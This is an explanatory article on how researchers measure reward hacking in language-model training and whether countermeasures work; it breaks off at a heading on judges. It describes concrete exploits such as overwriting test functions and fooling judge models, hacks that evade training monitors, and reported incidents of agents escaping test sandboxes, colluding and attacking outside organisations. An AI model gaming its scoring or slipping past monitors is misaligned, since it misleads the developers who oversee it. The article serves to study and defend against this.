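# Measuring whether countermeasures reduce reward hacking and its generalization

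## What reward hacking is and why a fall in it can mislead

Reward hacking is getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a training method that scores a system's attempts at tasks and makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use this method, and their models regularly find flaws in the scoring. Developers then alter the training and measure whether the hacking has fallen, but the measured amount can fall even when the model behaves no better.

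### How a score shapes a model

Training repeats four steps. The developer gives the model a task, such as a programming problem. The model produces a rollout, which is one complete attempt at the task. Rollouts for the same task usually differ because the model picks each word partly at random. A scorer then gives each rollout a number, called the reward. Finally, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-reward rollouts more likely and low-reward rollouts less likely.

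Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in this way. At each step the model wrote 16 attempts at each of 16 programming problems. A run (one complete training of a model) lasted 400 steps and produced about 100,000 attempts. Nobody reads that many, and the algorithm's only signal is the reward.

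The reward can come from a model that predicts which answers people would prefer, from another AI model acting as judge, or from a program that checks the result. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes all three as stand-ins for what the developer wanted. Let r*(x, y) be how well attempt y at task x does what the developer wanted, and let r̃(x, y) be the reward the scorer gives it. Nobody can compute r* directly, so training raises r̃ instead. The survey calls the difference r* − r̃ the proxy gap. Reward hacking begins when training moves a model towards attempts with a high r̃ and a low r*.

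In the Qwen3-4B experiment, for example, an answer to a programming problem earned 0.5 points if the code compiled and another 3.0 if it passed the unit tests, which run the code on sample inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. A function named run_tests() ran these tests, but an answer could bypass them by defining its own function with that name. A model could therefore collect all 3.5 points by writing an empty run_tests(), without solving the problem.

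Around when hacking took over, the model solved roughly 35% of the problems it honestly attempted. If every attempt compiles, an honest attempt earned 0.5 + 0.35 × 3.0 = 1.55 points on average, less than half what the shortcut earned. The difference is larger on a problem the model cannot solve. Suppose fifteen of its sixteen attempts fail honestly and one overwrites the tests. The overwriting attempt gets the only high score, so the update pushes the model towards it. In the standard set of hard problems, every run without a countermeasure ended in reward hacking.

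An exploit is a particular way of getting the score without doing the task, such as overwriting the test function. A task and its scorer form an environment, which is hackable if the scoring has a flaw the model can use. The hack rate is the share of rollouts that are hacks, counting only rollouts in which a hack was possible. Exploits need not involve code. Wong and colleagues also built a medical chat environment whose scorer gave partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess, and the model became more sycophantic. In their biography environment, the scorer rewarded detail, and the model made up facts.

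In the summer of 2026 this kind of behaviour affected real organisations. During a July test of hacking skill, OpenAI agents (models that act through software tools over many steps) escaped their isolated test computers and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names cheating on the test as a primary driver. It also reports that complex cheating became more frequent, and earned reward, during a training run that fed into the main model involved, but claims only that this "may have contributed" to the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that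 the attack served mainly to find out how the test's automated scorer worked, though its investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to AI agents they considered often unreliable. Anthropic, another AI developer, then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found that its models had broken into three organisations. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes these cases as closer to an operational failure than to a misaligned model, since the instructions had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access. When OpenAI published its account, it was keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards in smaller training runs and evaluations. If those experiments measure reward hacking poorly, a decision to resume based on them could be wrong.

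### Countermeasures and what they may change

A countermeasure is a change to training meant to reduce reward hacking or its spread. The main kinds are these:

- Repairing the environment removes the flaw itself, for instance by running the tests where the submitted code cannot alter them.
- A penalty subtracts reward from rollouts that a monitor, a detector running during training, has flagged as suspected hacks.
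- Screening uses the same kind of monitor but drops the flagged rollouts from training, so that the model learns nothing from them.
- In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that the hack is acceptable, so that learning it does not spread to other behaviour.
- Corrective data are examples of the wanted behaviour, such as reporting a broken task instead of working around it, on which developers train the model further.

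Any of these may change how often the model hacks the tasks it trained on, which for the programming problems means overwriting run_tests(). It may also change how often the model hacks new tasks with other flaws, such as one where the model can open a file containing the expected answers. And it may change spillover, which is misbehaviour outside the hacked tasks, such as deception or sabotage, that appears after a model learns to reward hack. Wang and colleagues review experiments in which apparently harmless shortcuts grew into misconduct of this kind.

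These three can change independently. Once a developer has repaired the test function, the rate of overwriting on those problems is necessarily zero, which doesn't show what the model would do with a different flaw. Inoculation prompting permits the hack in training, so hacking on the trained tasks may not fall at all, and a developer who measured only those tasks would reject a method that had worked as intended.

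### How a measured fall can mislead

Suppose a developer applies a countermeasure and the measured hack rate drops from 80% to 10% (invented figures). There are at least seven ways to read too much into that drop.

Reward hacking may fall because the model has learned less of everything. A model that has barely improved in training will not have learned the exploit either, and a heavy penalty can leave a model worse than it started. In one of the harshest penalty set-ups that Wong and colleagues tried, 40% of runs degenerated, and the model learned to return only wrong answers. They counted these runs as failures, but someone counting only overwritten tests could have recorded them as successes.

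A fall in reward hacking can mislead if the developer tested only for exploits that were already known. A team that repairs run_tests() and then searches for overwritten test functions will miss a model that has switched to writing the expected outputs straight into its code. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists this kind of hard-coding among the behaviors of current agents. Such switching is a realistic worry. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, looked for rule-breaking shortcuts in attempts at its tests of hacking ability. Every model examined had attempted some, and models often tried several methods, including searching the internet for solutions, attacking machines outside the task and probing the test software for the answer. OpenAI writes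 in its technical report on the July incident that it has patched the vast majority of the hacks it has observed and that some still slip through.

A fall in flagged rollouts can mislead when the monitor used in training also does the measuring. Training rewards whatever gets past the monitor, so the fall can mean that the hacks have become harder to spot. When Wong and colleagues penalised hacks flagged by an AI judge, the surviving hacks more often included a justification, with 29% having a block of explanation after the code, against 5% in runs without a monitor. The judge's accuracy dropped by 43% on rollouts from three of the monitored runs. The accuracy of three other AI judges that had played no part in the training dropped by between 30% and 34%, so measuring with a different judge would also have hidden much of the problem, which a direct check for the exploit revealed.

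Such a loss of accuracy can also remove the model's incentive to attempt tasks honestly. With a penalty of 3.0 points and a monitor that catches 90% of overwrites and wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts, an overwrite earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3.0 = 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt earns 1.55 − 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.25. If the catch rate falls below 75% while the false alarm rate stays the same, overwriting earns more. The developer's log may still show fewer flagged hacks than it did before the catch rate fell.

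Hacking can also be absent by chance. Two runs that differ only in their seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the order of the training data, can have quite different results. When Wong and colleagues mixed easier problems into the training set, 60% of the runs without any countermeasure resulted in hacking. A researcher who trained a single model on that set with a useless countermeasure would have had a 40% chance of seeing no hacking and concluding that the countermeasure worked. This is one reason Wong and colleagues ran every experiment with ten seeds.

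A fall in the hack rate can mislead if nobody has measured spillover. In another invented example, a model could overwrite tests in 5% of rollouts, down from 80%, yet lie more often than before when a user asks whether its code works. A model with a low hack rate can also have learned other unwanted behaviour. Wong and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on hacks from three earlier runs and used it to penalise hacking in seven runs with new seeds. Hacking stayed low, but the models' activations shifted so that the probe's score for the same text dropped by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is evasion on the trained task, so it isn't spillover in the strict sense, but hack rates alone would not have shown it.

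The experiment may be too unlike the setting where its result will be used. Wong and colleagues worked with one small model that wrote no reasoning before its answers, in environments with flaws they understood in advance. OpenAI describes a far more capable agent that had to recreate a software package, found an unknown vulnerability in the testing interface and copied the original program into its submission. A penalty that stops a small model from redefining one function may do nothing to prevent such an exploit. The same model can also behave very differently in different surroundings. In what OpenAI calls preliminary experiments, its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the hacking test could drop more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and standing instructions of its commercial products. A countermeasure tested only under those conditions would have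 almost no misbehaviour to reduce.

Finally, a fall in reward hacking can mislead because something else may have changed at the same time. After the July incident, OpenAI set out to add more safety material to the earliest stage of training, extend the reward models that discourage misconduct, train for honesty and reduce the exploitation of flawed graders, all in its most capable models. If the next model hacks less, the drop alone will not show which change caused it, or whether a new mix of tasks did. Anthropic's three incidents pose the same problem. The newest of the three models stopped its attack once it concluded that the target was real, while the oldest recognised a real system and carried on. This difference may not reflect progress, because the models were working on different scenarios, and Anthropic cautioned that the three cases were not a controlled comparison.

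## Choosing the training environment: planted hacks and discovered hacks

A countermeasure can only show an effect on a model that would otherwise hack, so researchers must first produce such a model. They can leave a flaw in the scoring and wait for the model to discover it during reinforcement learning. They can also plant the hack beforehand by hinting at the exploit in the prompt, showing the model examples of it, or training the model on invented documents that describe it. Researchers call a model they have deliberately given a bad trait a "model organism", after the mice and fruit flies used in biology.

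Researchers plant hacks because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that a model already produces occasionally. If, hypothetically, a model wrote an exploit once in a million attempts, a training run of 100,000 attempts would have only about a 10% chance of including it. Planting removes this obstacle, but it also changes the model in ways that ordinary training might not, and a countermeasure that works on a planted hack may not work on a discovered one.

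### Leaving a flaw and waiting

The test-overwriting environment of Wong and colleagues, in which Qwen3-4B can earn full marks by redefining run_tests(), shows how much design goes into a discovered hack. The team took medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website of programming puzzles, and kept those whose reference solution passed every test. They then had the untrained model attempt each problem 16 times and removed the problems it solved every time. The model solved the remaining 1,230 problems in 20% of attempts on average. The team used 992 for training and 238 for testing.

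The prompt reveals little about the flaw. Each problem ends with a note that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the answer, but the prompt doesn't mention that the model can write that function itself. A developer could create this flaw by accident, by loading the tests before running the model's code. An honest solution and a hack earn the same 3.5 points, and the reward has no other term that would favour the hack, such as a penalty for long answers.

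In an earlier version of the environment, with 200 training steps and a smaller test set, the untrained model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. Hacking became common after 80 to 100 steps. By the end of training, the model hacked in about 79% of its answers, and in another 14% it solved the problem correctly but still overwrote the tests. Some answers contained an empty test function, some printed the results without checking them, and some checked only the examples in the problem statement.

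The untrained model almost never defined the test function, which is evidence that naming it in the prompt didn't just confuse the model into thinking it should write one. A model trained on the same problems without the flaw also hacked in roughly 0% of its answers. The team then tried two clearer prompts, one meant to convey that the function should raise an error for a wrong answer, and the other that defining the function would override the evaluation. Models still learned to hack within 200 steps under both, though the rate reached only about 21% with the first. The team ran each variant once, so the lower rate could be chance, or vague wording could account for part of the 79%. In the current version, the test set also replaces run_tests with one of eleven other names, such as verify_answer, which would expose a model that had only memorised the original name.

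A run took about three hours on four high-end graphics processors. Finding conditions under which hacking appears at all took more effort. The problem set had to be large enough for the model to learn something honest when the flaw was absent, and hard enough for it to start hacking within a reasonable number of steps. The team also tried two other flaws and preferred this one. But with a discovered hack, researchers can be certain that the reward produced the behaviour, and they can watch a countermeasure act on the habit as it forms. The researchers still influenced what the model discovered, because they selected a flaw that it finds quickly. One trick also works on every problem, which is probably untypical of real training.

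### When the hack does not appear

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried the same approach with a more varied set of flaws, but its models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt explicitly asked them to look for reward hacks. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, each with its own flawed scorer, plus one secure scorer for comparison. Some exploits were trivial, such as inserting a particular string as a comment, and others were hard for the best open coding models. The problem descriptions contained clues written to look like specifications, logs or error messages. The team mainly trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, both larger than the model that overwrote tests readily. It varied the mix of exploits and the training settings, and allowed either one attempt per problem or several.

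The number of exploits may explain much of the contrast. When one trick works on all 992 problems, each success makes the model more likely to use it on the next problem. With 26 tricks spread over 750 problems, each trick works on only about 29 of them, and success with one helps with another only if the model learns something general, such as a habit of looking for flaws. EleutherAI suspected that Qwen 3 models learn little of this kind, so it trained models directly on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on 13 new types. When asked to find hacks, both Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B used about 35% of the new exploits. Without being asked, GPT-OSS still hacked in about 25% of cases and Qwen in under 5%, so EleutherAI switched to GPT-OSS.

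Waiting for a model to discover a hack often fails, even when the flaw is simple. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), models solve number puzzles by combining given numbers to reach a target. The model returns two files, one with its solution and one with the test that checks it, and can edit both. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzles.

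Sometimes the model instead tries to hack before it has learned anything. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, gave two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, the ability to rewrite the test function on LeetCode problems without prompting them to use it. From the first training step, the models rewrote the tests in many of their answers. Most of these attempts failed because the models wrote real checks that their own solutions did not pass. Between about step 10 and step 25 the models went back to honest solving, then returned to hacking with tests that only printed a message. This pattern appeared in all five seeds for both models. Someone who stopped training at step 20 would have wrongly concluded that the hacking had gone away on its own.

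When Wu and Tang used easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never returned to hacking, but Llama, which solved fewer of them, did. They then limited how many correct answers per step could contribute to learning, and hacking returned sooner when the limit was lower. A researcher who waits for a discovered hack therefore needs problems on which honest attempts earn little reward.

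### Hinting at the exploit

A hint in the prompt is very easy to add, and a strong one makes hacking very likely, but it may change what the model learns. EleutherAI could get its Qwen models to hack by asking them to, but rejected the method because no developer would plausibly train a coding model with such a request. A model that hacks on request is following an instruction, so a countermeasure that stops it may be changing how the model follows instructions, with little effect on a tendency to exploit flaws.

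Hacking learned under a hint can also depend on the hint. When Khalifa and colleagues added a description of the loophole to the training prompt, two models used the loophole in nearly 100% of attempts. When they removed the description for testing, hacking almost disappeared. Inoculation prompting relies on this effect. But a researcher who uses a hint only to obtain a hacking model, and then tests without it, could attribute the whole drop to a countermeasure that does nothing. To avoid this error, the untreated and treated runs need the same prompts in both training and testing.

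A prompt can also describe the exploit and forbid its use, so that obedience can't explain any hacking that follows. Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS models still learned to hack under such prompts. But reinforcement learning then rewards the model for breaking an explicit rule, which may affect its other behaviour differently from rewarding it for exploiting a flaw that nobody mentioned. Wong and colleagues avoided hints, examples and length penalties because each may alter how far a result carries over to other environments.

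### Showing the model how to hack

Demonstrations are hacks included among the examples a model learns to imitate before reinforcement learning begins, and very few can be enough to plant the behavior. Khalifa and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini solve about 16,000 number puzzles and kept the 15,599 solutions that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, were hacks, because o4-mini had occasionally cheated when it couldn't find an answer. Nobody had asked it to cheat, and a developer who filters training data by test results alone would let such hacks through too.

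After imitating these examples, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B still almost never hacked. Within 100 steps of reinforcement learning they began to exploit the test, and their hack rates peaked at 80% to 90% during training. Neither model had learned to hack without the examples. As a control, the team removed every hack from the examples and repeated the training with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Hacking stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly. This is good evidence that the few bad examples caused the hacking.

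Demonstrations still don't guarantee that a model will hack. Llama-3.1-8B's hacking rate stayed near zero after the same preparation. Qwen3-4B, which overwrote tests in most of its LeetCode answers, stayed below 20% here. Whether a model hacks depends on the environment as well as the model, so a researcher has to check the particular combination of model and environment.

The team then varied the share of hacks among 2,000 examples, using 5%, 10% and 20%. Three small models began to hack later with 5% than with the higher shares. Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80% hacking at every share, while Qwen2.5-3B reached about 19% at the lowest share and 45% to 52% at the others. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the share of hacks matters, not the amount of data. The total amount of data was fixed, so it can't explain the differences. But the number of hacks rose with the share (100, 200 and 400),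 so the test can't separate the effects of those two.

Planting hacks by demonstration may also determine which exploit the model uses. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on the examples, cheated almost exclusively by making the test function always return True, which was one of o4-mini's tricks. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which found its hack through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target number to one it could reach. The models differ in size, so the examples may not be the only cause. Whatever the cause, a countermeasure that protects the test file would appear very effective on the first model but have no effect on the second.

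EleutherAI later took demonstration further by training GPT-OSS 20B only to imitate hacked solutions, with no reinforcement learning. This allowed many more experiments, gave a predictable learning curve, and avoided software problems with its reinforcement learning setup. But it is seriously limited for testing countermeasures, because imitation involves no reward to subtract a penalty from, and the model never searches for a flaw. The early hacks often looked accidental. At one early checkpoint, the reasoning in 62.5% of 56 successful exploits contained no word such as "exploit" or "bypass". At a later checkpoint, the figure was 16.7% of 192. EleutherAI says its method for predicting hacks needs testing in real reinforcement learning runs, where models can find exploits that nobody anticipated.

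### Predicting which exploit a model will find

With demonstrations, researchers can choose how often a model produces each exploit at the start and test whether this determines which one it learns, which they can't do if they wait for exploits to appear. *Which Loopholes Get Found* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) reports such an experiment with a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained on mathematics problems. The reward came from another language model that compared each answer with the correct one. Some of these judges accept a lone curly bracket as a correct answer, or the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them. The study covered 14 families of such worthless answers and seven judges.

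They calculated each pattern's exposure, which is the number of times per training step that the model can expect to earn a reward with it:

E = 256 × p × a

Here 256 is the number of answers per step, p is the share of the starting model's answers that consist of the pattern, and a is the share of problems on which the judge wrongly accepts it. As an invented example, suppose one pattern makes up 2% of answers and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, while another makes up 0.5% and the judge accepts it 90% of the time. Their exposures are 3.1 and 1.2, so the model should learn the first, even though the judge accepts the second at a higher rate.

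The team measured *a* by submitting one fixed string per pattern to the judge on 471 problems, and *p* by sampling 4,000 answers from the starting model, about 5% as many as in a full run. They recorded the exposures before training the model for 300 steps. They counted a pattern as exploited once its share of wrong but accepted answers had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

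Only 19 of the 174,760 answers sampled from the model on its own fell into any of the 14 families. Even if the judge had accepted all of them, exposure would have been below 0.03, about 70 times lower than for any pattern that a model exploited first. Three runs without planted examples showed no exploitation. To separate how often the model produces a pattern from how easily the pattern fools the judge, the team replaced some of the 2,000 examples in a short imitation stage with the worthless answers. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the team rotated these rates so that each pattern had each rate once across three seeds.

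Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first pattern to take off was the one with the highest exposure. The pattern that most often fooled the judge took off first in only six of these runs, and the pattern the model produced most often did so in only two. The effect of the dose alone was less certain. Among the main runs with four of the judges, no pattern took off at the lowest dose, 2 of 112 did at the middle dose, and 7 of 112 did at the highest. This trend falls just short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.056).

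It's easy to explain after a run why one exploit won, so advance predictions are much stronger evidence. Lyu and colleagues made such predictions for ten further runs. In six, they planted only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and chose pairs for which exposure and one of its two factors predicted different winners. Exposure predicted the right pattern each time, and that pattern took off within the predicted time range. In the other four runs, they blocked one pattern by rule, as a developer would when repairing a flaw, and exposure correctly predicted the next exploit in three. Blocking the pattern that had won the original run delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps in the two runs where they tried it.

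All the exploitation happened on hard problems. The algorithm compares the eight answers to each problem and gives each rewarded answer a weight of √(7(1 − q)/(8q)), where q is the share of answers rewarded. On hard problems the vulnerable judges accepted roughly 20% of answers early in training, which gives a weight of about 1.9. On easy problems they accepted about 64%, which gives 0.7. The same hack therefore got more than twice the weight when honest answers mostly failed. This agrees with Wu and Tang's result, and with the finding by Wong and colleagues that easier problems reduce hacking.

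Sampling a few thousand answers before training can therefore show whether a model has a chance of discovering a hack, though the cut-off will differ between set-ups. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 spread. Qwen3-4B, with a different task and learning rate, found its hack despite a starting exposure of about 0.2 by the same arithmetic (0.0009 × 256). Lyu and colleagues' study covers one small model, known exploits and up to 300 steps. Its main runs also replaced about a quarter of the imitation examples with worthless answers, far more than an ordinary developer would let through.

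### Teaching the exploit through documents

In synthetic document finetuning, researchers train a model on invented articles, papers or blog posts to teach it the facts or beliefs they contain. If the documents describe an exploit, the model can learn about it without any hint in the prompt, and the prompts in training and testing can be identical. The method takes considerable resources. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) gives an idea of the scale, although it used documents for a different purpose, to present reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. Two Claude models planned and wrote about 56,000 documents, some 200 million tokens (word fragments), which the team mixed in equal parts with ordinary text to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

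Teaching a model about an exploit doesn't guarantee that it will use it. After training on roughly 70,000 documents that described three exploits, Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters learned to hack during reinforcement learning, but two GPT-OSS models did not. GPT-OSS 120B has, however, discovered hacks unaided in a more varied set of coding environments. Models may also pick up an attitude toward cheating from the documents, because any text about cheating presents it as clever, harmless or wicked. In some models, training on the documents increases misalignment before any hacking has taken place.

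A discovered hack is better for testing a penalty or a screening rule, if resources allow. These countermeasures act while the model is learning to hack, but after planting they have to suppress a tendency it already has. Planting makes more sense when the model is unlikely to find the flaw in the training steps available, or when the study is about the effects of hacking after the model has learned it. The treated and untreated runs should then start from the same planted model, and a control should receive the same preparation without the hacks.

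### Checking the environment

The model should rarely hack in the environment before training. Qwen3-4B meets this standard with a rate of 0.09%, but that is only one hack in 1,130 answers (ten for each of 113 problems), so the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.5%. A team that samples only 100 answers and sees no hack can't rule out a rate of 3%. If the untrained model already hacks, as in the medical chat environment that Wong and colleagues built, researchers can still measure how far a countermeasure lowers the rate, but they can't treat the first appearance of hacking as a sign that training caused it.

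Untreated runs must hack reliably, which requires training them for long enough. They do so on the hard LeetCode problems but not on the easiest set. Wong and colleagues extended the runs on the easiest set from 400 to 800 steps to see whether hacking would appear later, and found only minor differences. Researchers should choose the problem difficulty, the flaw and the length of training before they try any countermeasure, and report the combinations that produced no hacking so that readers can tell how unusual the chosen environment is.

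The model also needs room to improve honestly. Otherwise, a countermeasure that preserves learning will look the same as one that prevents it. Wong and colleagues therefore removed the problems that Qwen3-4B always solved. Training the model in the patched environment, which has the same problems without the flaw, shows whether it can learn to solve more of them. The need for room to improve is in tension with the need for reliable hacking, since problems that are too hard leave the model nothing to learn except the exploit.

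Finally, the researchers need an exact label for each hack. In Countdown-Code, a program checks whether the arithmetic is right for the original numbers, so an answer that passes the submitted test but fails this check is a hack. In the LeetCode environment, the real tests serve as this check. Other flaws are harder to label. When Wong and colleagues tried prompts that displayed the test function and asked for it back, the model sometimes left it out, and they couldn't tell whether the omission was a mistake or a hack. Some of EleutherAI's flawed scorers had a similar problem because they had too few tests and passed honest code with bugs in it. The medical chat environment has no exact check and relies on a judge model, which matched human labels on 96% of 50 answers. A 4% error rate hardly matters if hacking falls from 80% to 10%, but it could easily obscure a fall from 6% to 2% (these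 hacking rates are invented).

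## Deciding what counts as a hack and counting it correctly

When a task has no exact check like those for the number puzzles and the LeetCode problems, researchers must decide what counts as a hack, how to detect it and what to divide the count by. These decisions can change a measured rate severalfold. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to judge programming solutions written by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 marked 4.5% of them as reward hacking, or 25.3% if the count included partial solutions that happened to suit the tests.

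### Successes, failed attempts and correct answers

A model that overwrites the test function may still have solved the problem, and it may also botch the overwrite. For the LeetCode environment, Wong and colleagues therefore sort rollouts into five groups:

| Label | Overwrote the test function | Passes its own version | Passes the real tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful hack | yes | yes | no |
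| Failed attempt | yes | no | not considered |
| Correct, with an attempt | yes | yes | yes |
| Correct | no | – | yes |
| Incorrect | no | – | no |

An outcome-based count includes only successful hacks, while an act-based count includes every rollout that overwrote the test function. For the trained Qwen3-4B in the early version of the environment, the outcome-based rate is 79%. Adding the 14% of answers that were correct but overwrote the function anyway gives an act-based rate of at least 93%. The extra 14% matters for training because those answers also earned full marks, which reinforced overwriting.

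Failed attempts earn no reward, but they are evidence that the model tends to hack. Most of the early test rewrites in Wu and Tang's runs failed, so counting only successes would have greatly understated hacking when many answers already contained an attempt. A countermeasure such as making the test file read-only can also turn successful hacks into failed ones without changing the model's tendency to hack. Reporting the three kinds separately makes this visible.

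The rule also has to state which acts count. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts any edit to the test files as a hack, even if the final answer is correct, because the policy given to the model in some conditions forbade such edits regardless of their result. It does not count reading the test files, which other benchmarks treat as a hack in itself.

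Some solutions fall between cheating and honest failure. Gabor and colleagues describe programs that solve small inputs properly but return a fixed answer for large ones, because that answer is usually right in the tests. These half-solutions made up 20.7% of Claude's submissions on well-posed problems, while submissions with hard-coded test answers made up 2.1%. The paper classes half-solutions as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking. Counting them as hacks or excluding them is defensible, but researchers should decide before seeing results. If a countermeasure pushed a model from hard-coding towards half-solutions, the measured hacking rate would fall sharply under a definition that counts only hard-coding, but might not fall under one that counts both.

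### Hidden tests

The simplest detector is a second set of tests that the model never sees. A program that only reproduces the expected outputs of the visible tests should fail the hidden ones. *EvilGenie* gives the model a folder to work in, with a hard programming-contest problem, a test script and most of the test cases. It holds back 30% of the cases, up to ten per problem.

Three commercial coding agents (OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI) produced 14 submissions that passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test. A manual review classified seven as hacks, three as half-solutions and four as honest attempts. Three of the honest programs were too slow and one missed an unusual case, and each failed only one hidden test. Hidden tests therefore wrongly flag honest programs with bugs as hacks, probably most often on the hardest problems, where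 countermeasures matter most.

Hidden tests also miss some hacks. Three of Claude's half-solutions passed all the tests, including the hidden ones, because the test cases covered the possible inputs poorly. Some of its hard-coded solutions failed even the visible tests, so a study that examines only passing submissions will miss them. Gemini once altered the test script but submitted a program that was correct under the original script, and no hidden test can detect that kind of tampering.

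One remedy is to require two signs of a hack. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) counts a hack only if the code contains one of three known ways of manipulating the test software and the submission passes the flawed evaluator but fails a strict one. Suspicious code alone is weak evidence because it may never run, or the solution may be correct without it. Different results from the two evaluators are also weak evidence alone, because the strict one may reject a program for unrelated reasons. But requiring both signs leaves out correct solutions that contain an attempted hack, and it misses exploits that aren't on the list.

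Faulty tests can also distort hack counts. In nine of the 154 *EvilGenie* problems, the tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. Codex hard-coded answers on 44.4% of these problems and 0.7% of the rest. A few faulty problems can therefore account for most of the hacks in a test set, and some of those hacks may be reasonable attempts to cope with a broken task.

### Tasks with no honest solution

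Researchers can also make the tests contradict the specification, so that any pass must be a hack. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) used Claude Sonnet 4 to alter the tests in two coding benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (contest problems) and SWE-bench (repairs to real software). One version changes a single expected value, so that a function that should return 4 must return 5 to pass. The other keeps the original test and adds a contradictory one. The instructions tell the model to follow the written specification and leave the tests alone. With one value altered, GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks and 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks.

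The method depends on the tasks being impossible. Zhong and colleagues ran the original correct repair and an empty one against each altered SWE-bench task and discarded any task that either repair passed. This removed 8.8% of the tasks with one changed value and 3.4% of the contradictory ones. They could not do the same for LiveCodeBench, which lacks standard solutions, so a few honest passes may remain there. A pass also may not be an attempt to cheat. Some models "corrected" the faulty test, which Gabor and colleagues consider arguably desirable even though it broke the instructions. In another case, a model satisfied the altered test by keeping an outdated option working, and cited compatibility with older software. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding.

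ImpossibleBench misses hacking attempts that fail. Because honest work never passes its tasks, it also can't measure how often a model chooses to hack when it could pass honestly, and most countermeasures aim to change that choice.

Cheating rates also depend heavily on prompt wording. On the contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated in 92% of cases under a loose prompt and in 1% under one that told it to stop and report flawed tests. The choice of prompt did not significantly change scores on the original benchmark. Giving GPT-5 the option to flag a task for human attention cut its cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%. This sensitivity is another reason to give treated and untreated models the same prompts.

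### Planted flaws with automatic logging

Researchers who build a flaw themselves can also write a program that records its use. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) does this for TextArena, a collection of text games such as Wordle and Battleship. Hack-Verifiable TextArena adds a simulated file system and up to two flaws to each game. In single-player games, the flaws are a file containing the solution and a bug in the game's code. In two-player games, one file reveals the opponent's instructions and another lets the model insert text into what the opponent reads. A program between the model and the game checks every action and flags any use of a flaw, so no reader or judge is needed.

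Across 21 games and twelve models, the average hack rate was 17.2%, but it depended strongly on the flaw. GPT-5.4 never opened the solution file, while GLM-5.1, an open model, read it in 10% of cases and read the opponent's instructions in 60%. Both models exploited the code bug in 28% of cases, so testing only that flaw would have shown no difference between them.

Logging misses every exploit that the designers didn't plant. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) extended the method to 89 realistic command-line tasks, placing a folder with the reference solution and the tests among the model's files and logging any access to it. A model that found some other weakness in the task would count as honest, so the researchers treat their rates as a lower bound.

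Opening a file isn't always cheating, so some flags are false. A model may look out of curiosity, and a weak model may trigger a bug by accident. In the Wordle experiments, a model that had hacked once almost always did so again in later games, so the repeats were unlikely to be accidents, but this doesn't show why it looked the first time. In one command-line task, Claude Opus 5 read a test file containing the full solution, told the user so and offered to redo the work without it. This is logged the same way as silent copying. The notice in the planted folder, as printed in the paper, describes the contents but doesn't forbid reading them, so reading them broke no explicit rule in the runs without an added warning.

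Roth, Bercovich and Efroni also ran four of their models on other benchmarks. The models hacked 78% to 100% of the ImpossibleBench tasks and at most 2% of the EvilGenie tasks. GLM-5.2 hacked most often of the four in the command-line tasks and least often on ImpossibleBench. A countermeasure could therefore look useless on ImpossibleBench, where there is almost no room for improvement to show, or completely effective on EvilGenie, where there is hardly any hacking to remove.

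### Judges and human readers

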